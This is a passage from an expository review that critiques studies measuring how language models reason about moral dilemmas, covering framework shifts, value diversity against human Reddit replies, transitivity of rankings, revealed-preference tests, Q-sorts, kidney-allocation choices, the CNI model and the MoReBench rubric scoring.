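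The choice of four steps has a similar problem. The researchers chose four after letting six OpenAI models use as many steps as they needed, and 61 per cent of the answers had four. But the prompt for that trial said that two to five steps were typical and included an example with three steps, which were to identify the issue, consider intentions and evaluate consequences. GPT-4o gave 280 four-step answers, and in 261 of them it copied the example's labels for the first three steps. The researchers then grouped the models' step labels by similarity and based their four neutral instructions on the groups. So the sequence partly reflects the researchers' example rather than how the models would reason without it. It also doesn't suit GPT-5 particularly well, which used five or more steps in 88 per cent of its trial answers.

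A prescribed format allows fair comparisons between models that all follow it, but it can't show how many steps a model would take, or in what order, without being told. To find out, researchers could let models write freely and have coders divide the text afterwards. They could also switch the instructions for steps 2 and 3. If welfare moved to step 2 along with its instruction, that would show that the pattern comes from the prompt.

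### Is a change of framework disorder?

The justification for Heinz's theft changes between consequences and duties at every transition in coder A's version. This isn't disorderly, because someone who weighs a promise against a loss has to mention both. A change would be a fault if the writer dropped a consideration without explanation, or used one principle for Heinz and an incompatible one for the druggist. Counting changes can't distinguish such faults from ordinary weighing.

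Huang and colleagues tested whether keeping to one framework helps. Six models judged 100 scenarios and matched the benchmark's answer 60.8 per cent of the time when they reasoned in steps and could use any framework. When the researchers made them use a single one, the figure fell to 53.4 per cent. This is good evidence that imposing a framework lowers agreement with the benchmark. It is weaker evidence that changing frameworks helps, because the models also could not pick the most suitable framework, and the 53.4 per cent is an average over all five, including ones that fit a scenario badly. When models were free to choose, answers that kept to one framework were right 63.8 per cent of the time and those that changed at every transition were right 61.8 per cent of the time, a difference that chance could easily produce.

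Human readers judged 94.4 per cent of the changes of framework they examined to be logically justified, and gave stable and changeable answers almost identical coherence scores, all about 81 out of 100. The automated scorer rejected nearly all the changes. Its average score for how well an answer justified its changes was about 0.19 out of 1. Answers with no changes automatically got a 1, which accounts for 0.16 to 0.18 of that average, so the answers that did change framework must have averaged only about 0.01 to 0.03. At least one of these measures is not working, and researchers shouldn't use the automated one to show that models reason badly until they know which.

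One result suggests that changes may indicate weakness. The researchers took 20 stable and 20 changeable answers and tried to talk the models out of each with three kinds of persuasion. The models revised their judgement in 88 per cent of attempts on the changeable answers and 68 per cent on the stable ones. Arguments about consequences accounted for most of this gap. A model that has already considered consequences may be more open to another argument about them, which could be a virtue if the argument is good. The sample is also small, with three attempts on each of 40 answers.

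### Values in human and model reasons

None of these studies shows whether people would give different reasons, because no people answered the same dilemmas. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and others reply with a verdict and reasons. One user, for example, wouldn't pay for a brother's graduate school. Each dilemma had about 32 human replies, and the researchers asked each model for the same number.

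A program extracted the values mentioned in the reasons, and the researchers reduced 3,783 different expressions to 60 values with the help of five annotators. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, including autonomy, care and honesty. But models relied more heavily on their own ten most common values, which made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of mentions by models and 5.5 per cent by people.

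The gap is smaller within single dilemmas. The researchers measured variety within each dilemma by normalized entropy, which is 0 if every reply mentions the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. If the researchers normalized by all 60 values, these scores correspond to about ten equally common values for people and six or seven for models. Together, the two results suggest that models lack variety partly because they return to the same few values across dilemmas, while people mention different values in different dilemmas.

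This comparison does not show that a person considers more values than a model does, because the human replies to a dilemma come from about 32 people with different lives, while a model's come from one system. A single person who answered the same question 32 times would probably repeat himself too. Forum users can also read earlier replies and may try to add something new. The models also read slightly different text, because GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the dilemmas to make them less recognizable. To compare individual reasoners, researchers should count the values in each reply or ask the same people about many dilemmas.

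Models can also draw on a wider range of values when asked. Russo and colleagues gave them sets of values to use in their answers, sampled from human replies on similar topics, and the share of the top ten values fell from 81.6 to 51.3 per cent. The average gap between the share of people and the share of models that found an act acceptable also fell, from 22 percentage points to 8. A value profile, like a P score, therefore describes what a model does under particular instructions.

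### The same dilemmas in other languages

GPT-4's DIT rankings received similar scores in English and Russian, although its verdicts differed. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in written reasoning. The researchers gave moral questions to 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. On UniMoral, which has separate human answers for each language, the models matched those answers much better in English (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in Arabic (0.47) or Hindi (0.32).

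The researchers then used an LLM judge to code the explanations of one model, Qwen-3.5-27B. The judge marked which of 15 phases of reasoning each explanation contained, such as identifying the people affected or applying a principle, and how far the explanation relied on each of ten ethical frameworks. The phases were broadly similar across all six languages. Utilitarianism was the most common framework in five of them, and duty was the most common in Hindi. The researchers conclude that language changes a model's judgements more than the reasoning behind them.

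That may be right, but the evidence doesn't allow a precise comparison. The verdicts come from 13 models and the reasoning from the one that performed best, and there is no common scale for comparing differences in verdicts with differences in frameworks. Broad categories also make texts look alike. A model could identify a problem, apply a principle and appeal to welfare in both Spanish and Arabic, yet give different answers about whose welfare matters. An expert's labels for the phases agreed well with the judge's, with a kappa of 0.73 in English and 0.68 in Hindi, but each figure is based on 20 explanations, and nobody checked the other four languages this way. The Hindi explanations were also shorter, so the exception could reflect poorer command of the language as well as a different moral outlook.

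Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, examined whether models are more lenient in the languages of countries where institutions work badly. He asked six models in nine languages about acts such as paying an official informally for a permit. Besides collecting ratings, he planned to compare the "reasoning architecture" of the answers, and he set a minimum level of agreement between raters in advance. Kappa for reasoning architecture was 0.41, below that minimum, so he did not run the comparison.

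The study therefore provides no evidence either way about whether the form of reasoning differs between the nine languages, but it does provide evidence that overall form is hard to code. Raters can probably agree more easily on whether a text mentions the law than on how its argument is organized, which is closer to what "structure" means. A preset minimum for agreement guards against reporting a comparison when raters disagree this much, since their disagreement could hide a real difference between languages or make a chance difference look real.

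### Reconstructing an argument

Labelling the reasons and recording their order does not measure whether they support the verdict. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) approach this in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* by giving models either the premises or the conclusion of an argument and asking them to supply the other. They took arguments from three articles in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and rewrote each as explicit premises and a conclusion. In one, the premises are that if only pleasure mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure; that refusing is not irrational; and that friendship and knowledge have value of their own. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

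An LLM judge compared the answers with the stored ones and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct claims that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. These scores can understate how well the models did, because the prompt told them to list all the conclusions the premises support, while the answer key had only one. A model that lists four conclusions, one of which matches the key, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40, near the bottom of the range. The judge also gave no credit when a model split a two-part conclusion into two correct halves.

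When the researchers changed the format, telling models how many premises to supply made the biggest difference, raising Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.51 to 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.49 to 0.67 on those questions. In the follow-up, all five models received the same instructions, which explained the scoring and gave the number of premises, and the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Kierans and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent weakness came from the format. That is largely convincing, though the number of premises is also a hint about the content, since someone told that an argument has three premises knows to keep looking after finding two. Format also didn't explain all the differences between models. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.1 scored 0.73 at recovering conclusions, while the other four scored between about 0.44 and 0.52.

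The test may also measure memory of the arguments. When the researchers removed the source passage and left only the premises, the models did about as well at finding the conclusion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably better. The arguments are famous, so the models may remember them. Separating reconstruction from recall would require new arguments about unfamiliar cases.

The scoring is not yet reliable enough for small differences between models to be meaningful. The judge agreed with a human rater at a kappa of about 0.52, the same as the two coders in the example above. A single model wrote all the reference arguments. Experts removed the bad ones but did not add any that the model had missed, so an answer can lose points for a sound premise that is not on the list. No people have taken the test, so nobody knows whether 0.58 is a poor score or close to what a philosopher would get.

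## Can structure be inferred from choices and rankings alone?

Choices and rankings reveal only part of the structure. A large set of choices can show whether someone's verdicts fit one order of priorities and whether a single consideration overrides the rest, but not why the person has those priorities. Some researchers prefer choices to stated reasons because a language model can write a plausible justification for whatever it picks. Choices also don't need coders, which avoids the disagreements over labels that weaken studies of written reasons. But researchers need many choices, because a single one, such as stealing the drug for Heinz's wife, fits almost any set of priorities. A set of 20 or 30 linked choices rules out most of them.

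### Judgements that go in a circle

Suppose a model judges that injuring someone is worse than lying, that lying is worse than betraying a friend, and that betraying a friend is worse than injuring someone. Each judgement is defensible alone, but no ranking of the three wrongs is consistent with all three judgements. Judgements that avoid such cycles are transitive, meaning that if x is at least as bad as y, and y is at least as bad as z, then x is at least as bad as z. The money pump is a well-known argument against cycles. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge him a little for each swap until he owns what he started with and has less money.

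A model's answers vary between runs, so researchers have to decide how often it must call injury worse than lying before they credit it with that ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied three standards:

- Under the weak standard, there must be one ranking that the model follows at least half the time in every pair.
- Under the strict standard, it must follow one ranking at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair.
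- Under the mixture standard, the model may have several rankings and use a different one each time, as a person might on different days.

A mixture may seem to allow anything, but every ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. The probabilities therefore have to satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

If a model picks x over y 90 per cent of the time and y over z just as often, it has to pick x over z at least 80 per cent of the time.

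The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, and offences against liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats. In another, an American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are. Seven descriptions make 21 pairs, and the model had to choose the worse wrong in each pair. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, from more to less serious, and presented each set in two versions, with the order within every pair reversed in the second. They read the probabilities that a model gave to "1" and "2" as its first word, so they didn't need to repeat the questions, but they had to turn off the models' reasoning to do this. The table shows how many of the 12 versions met each standard.

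| Model | Weak | Strict | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (out of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' choices have only partial and unstable order. The choices are still far from random. Only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns of 21 choices are transitive, so a model choosing at random would almost never meet even the weak standard. Of the 24 sets that failed it, 15 had only one cycle among the 35 possible groups of three. Near ties could explain many of these failures, because the researchers had grouped wrongs of similar seriousness. For example, a model that chooses A over B 51 per cent of the time, B over C 51 per cent and A over C 49 per cent is close to indifferent, but its choices form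 a cycle.

A model can also fail the mixture standard even when it clearly ranks the three wrongs, as with probabilities of 99, 99 and 90 per cent. Wasson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Regenwetter and colleagues in which people's moral judgements were transitive. But researchers have to estimate people's probabilities from repeated choices and allow for sampling error, so small violations can go unnoticed. The two results therefore don't show that people are more transitive than models.

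The order within each pair was a more serious problem. When the researchers reversed it, the model's ranking or its pattern of cycles changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. Llama 4 ranked a coach celebrating with the opposing team as the least wrong of seven acts in one version and the most wrong in the other. Both rankings were transitive, but they can't both describe what Llama 4 treats as worse.

### How averaging creates order

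Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before they look for priorities. When Wasson and colleagues did this, four of the five models met both the weak and the mixture standards. All four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as had most people in Regenwetter's study. An invented example shows how averaging can produce such an order even when the individual choices don't follow one.

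| | Injury worse than lying | Lying worse than betrayal | Injury worse than betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Questions in set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Each set contains a cycle, and the two cycles run in opposite directions. Averaging the two sets gives a ranking with injury as worst, then lying, then betrayal. The average also passes the mixture test, which neither set passes on its own.

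The paper says that the averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from individual sets of questions. Its tables contradict this for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking appears in both versions of the fourth set. The claim holds for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, whose averaged rankings describe priorities that they never showed on any single set.

### Do choices stay consistent when the options change?

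Economists test consistency by changing what people can afford. Suppose a donor has $12 to spend on meals and blankets for a shelter. When meals cost $1 and blankets $2, he buys 2 meals and 5 blankets. When the prices are reversed, he buys 5 meals and 2 blankets. Each time, he could have bought the other bundle for $9 and had $3 left over. He has therefore shown that he prefers each bundle to the other, which no stable preference can explain if he always wants more of both.

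The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including ones that run through a chain of choices. If someone's choices satisfy it, we can assign every option a value so that each choice was the highest-valued option available. Few people satisfy GARP perfectly over many choices, so economists also measure how far someone falls short. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest share of each budget that we can count without creating a contradiction. An index of 1 means that the choices satisfy GARP. The donor's index is 9/12 = 0.75, because the contradiction disappears if we assume that he wasted a quarter of his money.

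*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) adapted this approach to moral questions. Each of 39 models answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 5, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, or to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. In each of 161 rounds, the model chose from 100 possible sets of answers. A constraint that changed between rounds linked the answers, so a model might have to agree less with one statement to agree more with another. Seror's version of the test allows a model to prefer any point on the scale, because higher answers are not always better in a survey.

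Seror compared each model's index with those of simulated respondents who chose at random from the same 100 options. A model passed at the 5 per cent level if it was more consistent than 95 per cent of them. He didn't require perfect consistency because the options were drawn at random and might not include the one a consistent model would choose.

| Significance level | Models that passed (of 39) | Passes expected if all chose at random |
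|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 7 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 |

More models passed than chance would produce, so some probably had fairly stable preferences. But 30 of the 39 failed even at the 10 per cent level. Seror emphasizes that every provider had at least one model that passed at the 5 per cent level. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about two of the seven passes at that level could be luck, and providers with several models had several chances. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

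A model can also pass without much of a moral outlook. Seror estimated the answers each model would give if it were free to choose. For the seven models that passed at the 5 per cent level, these answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A model that always picked the option nearest the middle would be highly consistent without distinguishing honesty from privacy. Seror accepts that his method can't identify where the consistency comes from.

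### Sorting the same 140 statements

Surveys of values usually present one statement at a time, which can make two systems look alike when their priorities differ. Suppose two models rate the importance of five duties on a scale from 1 to 5, and researchers average each rating over many runs.

| Duty | Model A's average | Model A's rank | Model B's average | Model B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
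| Save lives | 4.8 | 1 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Tell the truth | 4.7 | 2 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Keep promises | 4.6 | 3 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Obey the law | 4.5 | 4 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Respect property | 4.4 | 5 | 4.4 | 5 |

Both models average 4.6 overall, and they never differ by more than 0.3 on a single duty. Their rankings, however, are unrelated. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, uses the difference d between the two ranks of each duty:

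ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0.

If each model acts on its ranking, A will tell Heinz to steal the drug and B will tell him not to. Rankings have the opposite weakness of turning small differences into large ones. If the gaps of 0.1 are only noise, the two rankings are noise as well.

A Q-sort forces people to set priorities by limiting how many statements they can place at each level of importance. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, gave the same 140 moral statements to 35 people and to 12 models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The people sorted the statements into nine columns, from −4 to +4, with room for 8 statements in each end column and 28 in the middle. The models ranked all 140, and a program filled the columns from their rankings. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two randomness settings, which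 produced 240 sorts.

To compare whole orderings, the researchers first grouped people whose sorts resembled one another. They found three viewpoints, held mainly by 22, 8 and 5 people. Each statement had a score for each viewpoint, and the three scores served as its coordinates in a space. The researchers built a similar space for each model from the ways its ten sorts varied. They compared the spaces using two measures. Procrustes similarity rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, then correlates the coordinates. The other measure correlates the distances between every pair of statements in one space with the corresponding distances in the other. Both equal 1 for a perfect match.

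None of the models came close to matching people. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest Procrustes similarities, at about 0.37, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.04 and 0.07. By a rough calculation, unrelated spaces of this size would score around 0.1, because the rotation always produces some fit. The correlations between distances ran from −0.04 to 0.18. Newer models were not reliably closer to people, and GPT-5.2 had a lower Procrustes similarity than GPT-3.5 Turbo at both settings.

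These scores reveal less about a model's priorities than they appear to, because the human space is built from differences between people, while a model's space is built from differences between its own reruns, which may be little more than noise. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B each gave the same ordering in every run, so they got no score. A model that exactly reproduced the most common human viewpoint in every run would also get no score.

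Zheng and colleagues also compared models with people more directly, by correlating each model's average ordering with the human viewpoint it resembled most. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. These results support the conclusion that the models' orderings differ from people's, but only under one wording of the instructions. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its old and new average orderings was just 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other. That check used only three runs per wording, but it suggests that the model had no fixed ordering to compare with people's.

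The human data has problems too. The researchers recruited participants through personal networks, and only six listed English as a native language, though the statements were in English. The statement that a society is failing morally if it tolerates high levels of homelessness and hunger is at the very bottom of the most common viewpoint, which the researchers call "Empathic Protection". Participants had to put 56 of the 140 statements in the negative columns even if they agreed with all of them, so a low placement doesn't always mean rejection. This placement is still strange, and the researchers should check that participants understood the task before using their sorts as a standard.

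*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an even weaker human reference. It concludes that the links between values in two small models differ from those in people, but GPT-4o produced the paper's main reference diagram from a psychological theory.

### Who gets the kidney?

Choices between people with several characteristics can show how someone combines considerations. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (*Who Gets the Kidney?*, 2025) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared their answers with human answers from earlier studies. In one experiment, the patients were young or old (30 or 70), drank rarely or frequently, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission, which gives eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. The researchers compared the choices of 289 people with those from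 30 runs of each model.

A common way to estimate the weight of each attribute is to give it points and find the points that best predict the choices. Suppose youth is worth 3 points, rare drinking 2 and good health 2. An old, healthy patient who rarely drinks has 4 points and beats a young, frequent drinker with cancer, who has 3. If youth were worth 5 points, the other attributes together could not outweigh it, and every young patient would beat every old one. A standard formula converts a lead of d points into the probability of choosing the patient who is ahead:

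P = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

A lead of 1 point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 points gives 95 per cent.

This method has trouble with a model that always gives the same answer to a given pairing. The model would make the same choices whether it gave youth 5 points or 50, so its choices show that age comes first but not by how much. Dickerson and colleagues therefore had good reason to rank the patients by win rate, the share of seven pairings that each patient wins. If the least favoured young patient still ranks above the most favoured old one, age takes priority over all the other attributes.

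DeepSeek V3 and R1 followed that pattern and always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who drank less. People generally put age above drinking, but they could favour an older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had cancer. Two other versions of Gemini ranked the patients in the same order as people did, so reliance on a single attribute was common but not universal. Hosseini, who led the study, made the stronger claim in his university's account of the work (Fetzer, 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*) that chatbots "fixate on a single factor" instead of balancing several.

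The human result may not show that anyone balances the attributes. Suppose 40 per cent of people look only at age, 30 per cent only at drinking and 30 per cent only at health. The group would choose an old, healthy person who rarely drinks over a young person with cancer who drinks often by 60 per cent to 40. It would seem to weigh all three attributes, although each member looked at only one. Wasson and colleagues found the same problem in averaged model answers. Each participant made all 28 choices, so researchers could check for this by analysing each person's choices separately.

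### Refusing to choose

In another experiment, the researchers added the option of flipping a coin and measured indecision as the share of answers that used it. People chose the coin fairly often across all the scenarios, but models hardly ever did. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still chose it much less often than people. When the researchers replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney or that more information was needed, models still rarely used them.

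The coin is better evidence of hesitation than disagreement between answers is. When forced to choose, people went against the majority in 17 per cent of answers, and models did so in 0.2 to 6 per cent. But this compares many people with one system, as the comparison with Reddit users did, and people can disagree even when each is completely sure. Dickerson and colleagues reply that users will consult one model repeatedly, so its answers should reflect the range of human views. That is a reasonable standard for a system that advises many people, but it leaves open whether an individual hesitates more than a model does.

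People may also flip a coin when they are not undecided. They may firmly believe that two people with an equal claim to life should have an equal chance or, as Hosseini suggests, they may not want to be responsible for the outcome. To separate these motives, researchers could make one patient slightly better off on every attribute. Someone who flipped because the case was close should then stop, while someone who believes in equal chances should keep flipping.

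Training can make a model undecided more often without teaching it when to be undecided. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more. With the coin available, Qwen3-14B's accuracy in predicting people's answers rose from 45 to 66 per cent. The trained models flipped the coin often, but more than 60 per cent of their flips were in cases where people had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where people had flipped. A model with the same overall rate of indecision as people may therefore be undecided in quite different cases.

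### Consequences, norms and inaction

The usual trolley problem can't show why someone refuses to kill one person to save five. He may care little about the number of lives, care a lot about the rule against killing, or prefer to do nothing in any dilemma. The CNI model, developed by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, separates these explanations. In the model, a person decides by consequences with probability C. If he doesn't, he follows the relevant norm with probability N. If he does neither, he chooses inaction with probability I.

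Researchers estimate C, N and I by varying whether a norm forbids or requires the act, and whether the act does more good or more harm. Suppose C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6.

| Situation | Probability of acting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, act does more good | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.44 |
| Norm forbids the act, act does more harm | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.14 |
| Norm requires the act, act does more good | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.79 |
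| Norm requires the act, act does more harm | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.49 |

The trolley problem covers only the top row, where someone with C = 0.44 and N = 1 would also act 44 per cent of the time. So would someone with C = 0, N = 0.2 and I = 0.45, who ignores consequences. The other rows distinguish these people. C is the difference between the first two results, 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30. The two situations in which acting does more harm then give N = (0.49 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.5.

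Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six language models on questions designed for the CNI model. Each model rated how acceptable an act was, first alone and then after discussing it with one or two copies of itself. In a separate set of dilemmas about directly harming someone to help more people, all six models became more accepting of the harm in groups. The CNI questions were meant to help explain why.

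Across the six models, ratings on these questions rose significantly only where the act both did more good and respected the norm. Keshmirian and colleagues infer that discussion made the models more sensitive to consequences and left the other two quantities unchanged. They note that human groups show the same pattern. But they compared ratings instead of estimating C, N and I, and the three are hardest to tell apart in this situation. The probability of acting here is 1 − (1 − C)(1 − N)I, which rises if C or N goes up or if I goes down. Greater sensitivity to consequences should also have lowered the ratings of acts that did more harm than good. The results for individual models are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes both positive and negative coefficients as increases. The study is good evidence that discussion can change a model's verdicts, but it doesn't establish why.

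### Which of these measures are about structure?

Some of the quantities above meet the condition that people with rival outlooks can score equally well, and others don't.

| Quantity | Could someone with opposite priorities get the same score? |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | Yes. A ranking turned upside down is still a ranking. |
| Efficiency index | Yes. It depends on whether choices contradict one another, not on what they favour. |
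| Repeatability of a Q-sort | Yes. Any ordering can be the same every time. |
| Reliance on one attribute | Yes. Always choosing the heavier drinker relies on drinking just as much. |
| Rate of coin flips | Usually, but the flip can express a belief in equal chances. |
| Attribute weights | No. They say which patients someone favours and by how much. |
| Similarity to people's Q-sorts | No. It rewards having the same priorities as the people in the study. |
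| C, N and I | No. Consequentialists and their critics disagree about how much consequences and norms should count. |

The quantities that fail as measures of structure are still useful for describing positions, meaning what a person or model favours. A difference between a model's attribute weights and people's is a difference in position, so it doesn't show that either reasons better.

Consistent choices can't show that the reasoning behind them is good. A model that always gave the kidney to the richer patient would be transitive, repeatable and decisive. Cycles also don't always come from carelessness. A doctor who favours youth, light drinking and more dependents, and chooses whichever patient is ahead on at least two of the three, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A while applying the same rule each time.

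| Patient | Age | Drinks per day | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 4 | 2 |

She chooses B over A because B drinks less and has more dependents. She chooses C over B because C is younger and has more dependents, and A over C because A is younger and drinks less. She has applied the same rule each time, yet her choices form a cycle. This is a defect in the rule, since she can't use it to choose when all three patients are waiting. But a doctor who looked only at age would never have this problem, and would score higher on a test of transitivity by ignoring the other two considerations. Researchers who report how transitive a model is should therefore also report how many considerations affected its choices.

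## Can the quality of reasoning be scored when no answer is agreed to be correct?

Researchers can partly score the quality of reasoning without an agreed answer. People who disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug can still agree that a good answer would mention his wife's life and the druggist's claim to be paid, and would explain why one outweighs the other. Researchers can turn such points into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and check which ones an answer meets. Or they can show people two answers and ask which is better reasoned. A rubric can give a high score to an answer that merely lists many considerations, and human raters can mistake good prose for good reasoning.

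### Scoring an answer against a rubric

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In 59 per cent of the dilemmas a person wants advice, and in the rest an AI system has to act on its own. One dilemma concerns the leader of a Himalayan expedition whose most reliable climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. If the team turns back, it loses its chance to do medical research at that altitude.

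Each rubric has 20 to 49 criteria, for a total of 23,018. The experts weighted each criterion from +3, for something whose absence makes an answer fundamentally flawed, to −3, for a severe error. A second expert then edited each rubric. An answer about the expedition gains 3 points for noticing that sickness in the strongest climber may be a warning for the others and 2 for considering the team's grant funding, but loses 3 if it recommends leaving Alex behind.

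An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids, ignoring minus signs. Its score is the share of the total weight it earns. Suppose someone writes: "Heinz should steal the drug, because his wife will die without it. The druggist has a right to be paid for his work, but Heinz should take it anyway." An invented rubric with four criteria would score this as follows.

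| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the wife will probably die without the drug | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recognizes the druggist's claim to be paid | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Explains why one claim outweighs the other | +3 | No | 0 |
| Recommends threatening the druggist | −2 | No | 2 |

Score = 100 × (3 + 2 + 0 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 3 + 2) = 70.

Adding that Heinz can pay later but his wife needs the drug now would raise the score to 100. An answer against stealing could also score 100 if it recognized both claims and explained the choice. A blank answer would score 20 because it doesn't recommend threatening anyone, and it would score 12 on the Himalayan rubric.

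An LLM judge, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues tested it on 100 dilemmas. Two experts who graded the same answers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75. Measured against the experts' grades, the judge's lowest F1 score in any category was 76 out of 100. That would mean about one wrong verdict in four if met and unmet criteria were equally common. Random errors would mostly shrink the measured differences between models, but a bias towards one model's way of writing could make equally good models score differently.

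The kappa shows that experts agree on whether an answer meets a criterion, but it doesn't measure whether they agree on which criteria belong in the rubric. To measure that, two experts would have to write rubrics for the same dilemma independently, and in MoReBench the second expert only edited the first one's rubric.

### Can both sides of a dilemma score well?

Chiu and colleagues tried to show that their rubrics don't favour either verdict. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts argued as well as they could for a randomly assigned action, and another group argued for the alternative. The two groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily produce.

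This comparison could not have detected whether the rubrics favoured one action over the other. If every rubric had given 0.7 to arguments for one action and 0.4 to arguments for the other, both groups would still have averaged around 0.55, because the researchers assigned the actions at random and each group would have argued for the favoured action about half the time. A better check would test whether the scores for opposing arguments within each dilemma differ more than the scores of two experts who argue for the same action.

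The criteria give some reason for doubt. The Himalayan rubric deducts 3 points from an answer that calls one option universally correct, so someone who thinks a leader may never gamble with a climber's life loses points for saying so. The instructions also let experts require a particular verdict in some dilemmas, mostly those where an AI system has to act.

The experts also wrote deliberately weaker answers, which scored significantly differently from the strong ones. This difference was close to guaranteed, because the experts were told to write poor answers by ignoring important considerations and overlooking many of the people affected, and the criteria count these omissions.

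### What the models scored

For their main results, Chiu and colleagues scored the chains of thought of 14 models from 2025, not their final answers.

| Dimension | What the criteria cover | Share of criteria | Average satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and assumptions | 39% | 52.7% |
| Logical process | How the considerations bear on each other | 24% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | The available actions and their implications | 16% | 50.1% |
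| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13% | 53.6% |
| Harmless outcome | No illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 81.1% |

The models did best at avoiding harmful advice, but this is partly because a model can satisfy a negative criterion by not mentioning the subject. They did worst at explaining how considerations interact. (The paper's text gives 41.5 per cent for this dimension, but the models' individual scores average 47.9.)

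MoReBench scores correlated only weakly with scores on tests of mathematics, coding, general expert knowledge and users' preferences, with correlations from −0.25 to 0.22. Chiu and colleagues conclude that skill in mathematics and coding does not predict moral reasoning, but 14 models are too few to support that conclusion. In so small a sample, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily show up as 0.2.

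The chains of thought are also not comparable. For closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, the researchers usually had only a generated summary. One summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro mentions analysing the effects on students, parents and coaches but describes hardly any. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score for logical process, 26.9 per cent. But in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) scored open-ended answers with the same rubrics and judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first out of 13 models. Its low score in the original study is probably due more to the summaries than to its reasoning, and the weak correlations may have the same cause.

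Length also affects the score, because a longer text has more chances to meet the criteria. Chiu and colleagues compared five model families, and the largest model did not score highest in any of them. They suggest that smaller models write out more of their steps. They therefore also report a corrected score, which is the original multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length in characters. With this correction, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. The correction is severe, since a 2,000-character text that earns 90 points drops to 45, below a 1,000-character text that earns 50. Which models score best depends on how heavily length is penalized, and the rubrics provide no way to choose the right penalty.

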